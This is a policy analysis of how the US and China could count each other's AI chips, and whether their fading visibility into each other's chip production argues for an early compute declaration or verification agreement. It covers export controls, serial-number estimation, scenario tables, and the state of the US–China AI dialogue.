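Harris and Harris want a government-backed project to develop superintelligence to use American or highly trusted parts, because China could tamper with the parts it makes. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. If a project managed this, China would lose the information it gets from selling parts and licensing rare earths. China's own rules also limit what it learns. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still bans sales of dual-use goods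 to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, made the same point in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Military buyers that cannot get a licence have no reason to tell Beijing what they are making.

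Harris and Harris expect moving these supply chains to take years, and believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. Outsiders cannot check their evidence, because it is mostly interviews, many anonymous, and parts of their report are redacted. If they are right about the penetration, China could learn from inside those companies how many chips they use, wherever the chips were made.

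Even now, China probably could not detect a modest secret project from production figures. A project of 500,000 H100e, as in Plan A's scenario, would use about 2 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. Even if China's highest estimate of that output were only 1.2 times its lowest, the gap between the two would be more than eight times the size of the project.

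## Whether lower visibility later is a reason to agree sooner

By the early 2030s, the United States and China will probably each know less about the other's chips than they do now, and the United States will probably lose more. People who want an agreement on AI could take that as a reason to hurry. The argument has three premises:

1. A baseline declaration is easiest to check while foreign companies still have records of the parts that went into the chips.
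2. If nobody outside a country records its production at the time, nobody outside can reconstruct it later.
3. Each year of delay therefore adds to the number of uncounted chips that a later agreement would have to tolerate.

Scher and colleagues make a looser version of this argument, warning that robust monitoring becomes less likely the longer governments wait. All three premises are roughly true, but they matter much more for some agreements than for others, and some reasons to wait are unrelated to counting chips.

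### Checking a declaration

If China declared all its AI chips at the end of 2026, US officials would have to check each part of the declaration against a different kind of evidence.

| Chips in the declaration | Evidence outside China | Effect of a later declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought under licence | US licences, Nvidia's sales records | Evidence stays good |
| Ascends with TSMC dies and Korean HBM | TSMC's and Samsung's sales records | Evidence stays good, but covers a shrinking share of the total |
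| Ascends with Chinese dies and memory | ASML's list of machines, leaks, some company accounts | More chips fall into this group every year |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Indictments, customs data, estimates of resellers' sales | Depends on whether smuggling continues |
| Chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad | Sellers' records, host governments | Depends on US rules for foreign data centres |

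Samsung's records of the memory it shipped in 2024 will be just as useful in 2030, so delay does not make the older part of China's chip stock harder to check. But that part soon becomes a small share of the total. If a country's output doubles every year, it makes more than half of its four-year total in the fourth year.

A declaration would be hard to check even now. ChinaTalk estimates that China has between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100e of compute in total. If China declared 2.5 million, the United States could not rule out that it had left out 2 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggled chips, and Beijing may not know how many there are either. To find out, it would have to ask Chinese companies to admit to purchases that could put them on a US blacklist.

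### Reconstructing past production

The best argument that governments need not hurry to agree is that inspectors inside China's chip factories could count new chips as well in 2032 as in 2027, provided they knew about every factory. But they could not count the chips that had already left, and the factories' own records might not be reliable.

Other evidence could show some past compute use. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study of leading Chinese models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers had trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The patterns indicate the type of chip but not how many the developers had, and the method works only on models whose weights outsiders can obtain.

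Serial numbers could reveal quantities. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If chips carry consecutive numbers and inspectors read a random sample of them, a good estimate is

total made ≈ highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ sample size) − 1

If inspectors read the serial numbers on 1,000 chips and the highest was 2,000,000, they would estimate that about 2,002,000 chips had been made. If China had declared only 1.5 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other 500,000. The method fails if the hidden chips all come from the end of the sequence or have their own numbering system. A government that expected inspectors could arrange either, so serial numbers would be most reliable for chips made before anyone was seriously discussing an agreement.

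### What two years of delay would cost

In the earlier hypothetical example, Chinese output doubles every year and outsiders miss either a constant 15 percent of it or a rising share. If an agreement then put inspectors in every factory, the error would stop growing. To express the error as a share of the world total, suppose the world starts with 20 million H100e, makes 20 million more in the first year and increases production 2.5-fold each year after that.

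| Missed chips | Agreement after two years | Agreement after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 15% error | 0.23 million (0.25% of world stock) | 1.1 million (0.21%) |
| Rising error | 0.33 million (0.36%) | 3.5 million (0.67%) |

Delay does little harm to an agreement like Plan A, which can tolerate a certain share of hidden compute. With a constant error, the missed share falls slightly. With a rising error, it nearly doubles but stays within the 0.1 to 1.4 percent of world compute that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide. In both rows, an agreement that could tolerate only 500,000 hidden H100e would be workable after two years but not after four. The argument for agreeing sooner is therefore much stronger for people who want to halt AI development, such as Scher and colleagues, than for the AI Futures Project.

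These shares depend on how fast the rest of the world builds chips. If world production grew by only 50 percent a year, the rising error would reach 1.9 percent of the world's stock after four years, which is above the AI Futures Project's range.

The AI Futures Project worries more about an agreement falling apart than about hidden chips. In an online discussion, one of its members estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040, and a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives two examples of fragile agreements. Russia suspended New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by his account, barely lasted two years.

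An agreement that starts earlier may also end earlier, but a baseline count would still be useful after a collapse. Each side would know what AI chips the other had when inspections stopped, and would only have to estimate what the other had made since.

A narrow range of estimates also makes disputes easier to settle while an agreement is in force. One critic of Plan A points out that someone still has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. If the United States knows Chinese output to within 10 percent, a discrepancy of 30 percent is clearly a problem, but if its highest estimate is four times its lowest, the decision will depend mostly on how much it trusts China.

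### Waiting for better tools

The strongest technical reason to wait is that nobody can yet monitor what a rival's chips are doing. Plan A relies on devices that would let each government check how the other's data centres use their chips. Alexander expects these to take one to two years to develop, but he may be more optimistic than most because he has recommended grants to organisations working on them. Baker and colleagues studied six ways of verifying an agreement and found that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built and tested.

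But counting chips does not require these devices, so the governments could do it while engineers finished the devices. If they waited and the devices took two years, the declaration would come in late 2028 at the earliest. Chinese memory will have replaced foreign memory in Huawei's chips by then, according to the faster forecasts. Plan A's scenario has the same weakness because its deal begins in 2029, although that is well before anyone expects Chinese lithography machines to print advanced chips in quantity.

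One drawback of counting chips without monitoring them is that a list of every chip's location could be used to target cyberattacks and, in a war, missile strikes. The governments could exchange totals without locations, but inspectors could not verify those totals with spot checks.

### Who gains from waiting

Some American officials would rather keep the US lead than trade it for an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the AI talks, said in November that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

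VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst who argued against selling H200s to China, said China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. If he is right, Beijing might become more willing to negotiate once it stops believing this. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 if it gets no foreign memory, so by his reasoning the United States may have more bargaining power in two years than it has now.

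Waiting to agree works only if export controls keep working. If CXMT solved its yield problems, or smugglers brought in much more memory, the United States would lose bargaining power and its view of Chinese output at the same time. If the controls hold, Chinese output will stay so small that waiting will do little harm, even if US estimates of it are poor. An early declaration would therefore protect the United States if the controls failed.

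The United States also has more to offer now. Beijing badly wants to avoid further controls, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral" in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Washington could, in principle, offer access to chips or tools in return for a declaration, but that offer would be worth much less to China if it made its own.

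China might refuse anyway. Alexander thinks it could agree to Plan A because it is losing the AI race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Some critics reply that Beijing might accept equality but not a deal that kept it behind, and that Washington would insist on staying ahead. A declaration alone would be easier to accept than a limit, since it would not stop China from building anything. But an honest declaration would show Washington how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

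China might also delay because it expects its compute to become harder to see. In a few years, it could sign the same agreement with more of its chips uncounted. But the United States would know this, and could respond by demanding more inspections or assuming the worst. Suppose China had 6 million H100e but US estimates ranged from 4 million to 12 million. American planners might prepare for 12 million, and no Chinese declaration would reassure them.

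While foreign sales records still cover much of its production, China can back up an honest declaration without opening every factory. Later, it might have to let American inspectors into SMIC to be believed. Unless it intends to cheat, a government that values secrecy about its factories therefore has a reason to declare early.

### How export policy changes the count

Selling Nvidia chips to China gives the United States a record of how many it has sold. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cites licensing data showing that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. No comparable figure exists for Huawei's Ascend chips.

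Even so, it is hard to work out how many of the licensed chips are in China. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US was thought to have licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, and that most had to stay outside the mainland. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) later reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. The forecast that H200s would supply about 60 percent of the compute China acquired in 2026 now looks much too high for the mainland.

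Nvidia's revenue also doesn't settle whether the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the generation that includes the H200 to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. At $27,000 each, the price IFP reports for Chinese buyers, that is about 89,000 chips. At that price, the 600,000 in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia sold most of them in earlier quarters, or it hasn't yet counted them as sales, or the figure is too high. US officials can check this against export records, which is much easier than estimating SMIC's yield.

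Sales of H200s to China would also reduce US uncertainty about its compute only in relative terms. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so each one counts as one H100e. If the United States believes that China has between 2 million and 4 million H100e and then sells it 1 million H200s, the range becomes 3 million to 5 million. The top is now 1.67 times the bottom instead of 2 times, but the range is still 2 million wide, so China could hide as many chips as before and would have a million more to use.

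The range narrows only if H200s replace chips that China would have made itself. If the sales reduced the uncertain part by a quarter, the range would run from 2.5 million to 4 million. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. But Ascend prices have been rising, so Huawei seems able to sell every chip it makes, and competition from H200s would probably reduce its prices before its output. Chinese production would be affected later, if lower profits and fewer orders slowed investment in new factories and tools.

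Beijing has more say than Washington in how far chip sales can delay the loss of visibility. It has limited H200 imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors, and Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" while China builds its own chip industry. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. If Beijing is determined to replace American chips, US sales can delay the loss only to the extent that Beijing lets companies buy them.

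Tighter controls affect the count differently depending on which route into China they close. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to stop smuggling. Companies there could previously buy chips for their data centres without a licence, so the rule will create new records. If it also reduces smuggling, it will shrink the largest source of doubt about China's recent acquisitions.

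The same rule restricts sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The United States can count chips in a Malaysian data centre much more easily than Ascends in Inner Mongolia, and the American suppliers of those chips can stop selling more. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Chinese developers will have less compute in the short term, but they will also have more reason to buy Chinese chips, which are the hardest to count.

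Controls on factory equipment involve a similar trade-off over a longer period, since they limit Chinese output but help Chinese toolmakers find customers. A US government that mainly wanted to limit China's compute would tighten these controls, while one that cared most about counting it accurately might keep allowing some equipment sales so that foreign engineers stayed inside Chinese factories. No US official appears to have defended equipment sales on those grounds.

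Visibility would improve in some ways over time. Nvidia has built optional software for its customers that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Reuters says may become part of the annual US defence bill in December, would require location checks and reports of diverted chips. Nvidia opposes such a requirement. If Congress passed the bill, US officials would know more about smuggled chips in 2028 than they do now, at least about newly sold ones whose owners had not disabled the software. The law would not help them track Chinese-made chips, and it might give Beijing another reason to prefer those chips.

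### The US–China AI dialogue

The two governments are talking about AI, but public accounts of the agenda do not mention counting chips. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first session of a new AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents to each other and to meet again before the end of the year.

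The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, in the next round, Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. The Chinese account is similar. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three topics: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring other countries into the discussion.

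Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised closer cooperation on AI in general terms. Officials had confirmed another session of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through the existing trade talks.

Chips came up mainly as a trade dispute. The Commerce Department issued its new restrictions three days before the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. Analysts quoted by CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the US-China truce.

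Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thinks that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If they are right, an early agreement is not an option in the next year or two, and the practical question is whether anything smaller could preserve a count of AI compute.

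The incident channel could help a little, because a chip declaration would need much the same arrangements. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. For a chip declaration, companies would report how many chips they own. Each government could start collecting those figures without telling the other, and would then have older records to show if an agreement came later. Those records would be weaker evidence than foreign sales records, but much harder to forge convincingly than figures the government produced on the day it signed.

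The officials preparing the AI dialogue also handle export controls and rare earths, so they could offer concessions in one area in exchange for information about another. But for the same reason, Beijing may keep the number of its chips secret as leverage.

### Four cases

The value of an early declaration depends on how fast each country moves chip production home. In the fast case for China, Chinese memory replaces foreign memory in 2027 and Chinese lithography machines print advanced chips by the early 2030s. Outsiders then have little more than a rough count of advanced wafers, and their highest estimate of Chinese AI chip output is four times their lowest. In the slow case, China depends on smuggled memory until 2029 and on ASML's machines until the late 2030s, and the highest estimate is twice the lowest.

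Fast onshoring means that American plants make 30 percent of US-aligned output from start to finish by the early 2030s, and slow onshoring means they make 10 percent. If China knew the American-made part only within a factor of two, its ratio for total US-aligned output would be about 1.4 with fast onshoring and 1.3 with slow, as calculated earlier. The gap in the table is the difference between the two countries' ratios. All of these ratios are illustrative. For comparison, the best estimates of Huawei's 2025 output give a ratio of about 1.5, and China's ratio for US-aligned output may be about 1.2, a gap of 0.3.

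The gap depends far more on the speed of Chinese self-sufficiency than on the speed of US onshoring. Onshoring matters mainly because it gives China its own reason to want declarations soon. If Chinese self-sufficiency is fast and onshoring is slow, the United States has the most to gain from an early declaration and China the least. If both are fast, each government expects to lose sight of the other's compute, so they might find it easier to exchange declarations. Slow onshoring is more likely for the rest of this decade, because most packaging will stay in Taiwan. China's progress could also be mixed, with memory following the fast case and lithography the slow one, which would put the US ratio between two and four.

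| Chinese self-sufficiency | US onshoring | US view of Chinese output | China's view of US-aligned output | Gap | Value of acting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Much worse (ratio 4) | Somewhat worse (1.4) | 2.6 | High for the United States, moderate for China |
| Fast | Slow | Much worse (4) | Slightly worse (1.3) | 2.7 | High for the United States, low for China |
| Slow | Fast | Somewhat worse (2) | Somewhat worse (1.4) | 0.6 | Moderate for both |
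| Slow | Slow | Somewhat worse (2) | Slightly worse (1.3) | 0.7 | Moderate for the United States, low for China; waiting for monitoring devices costs little |
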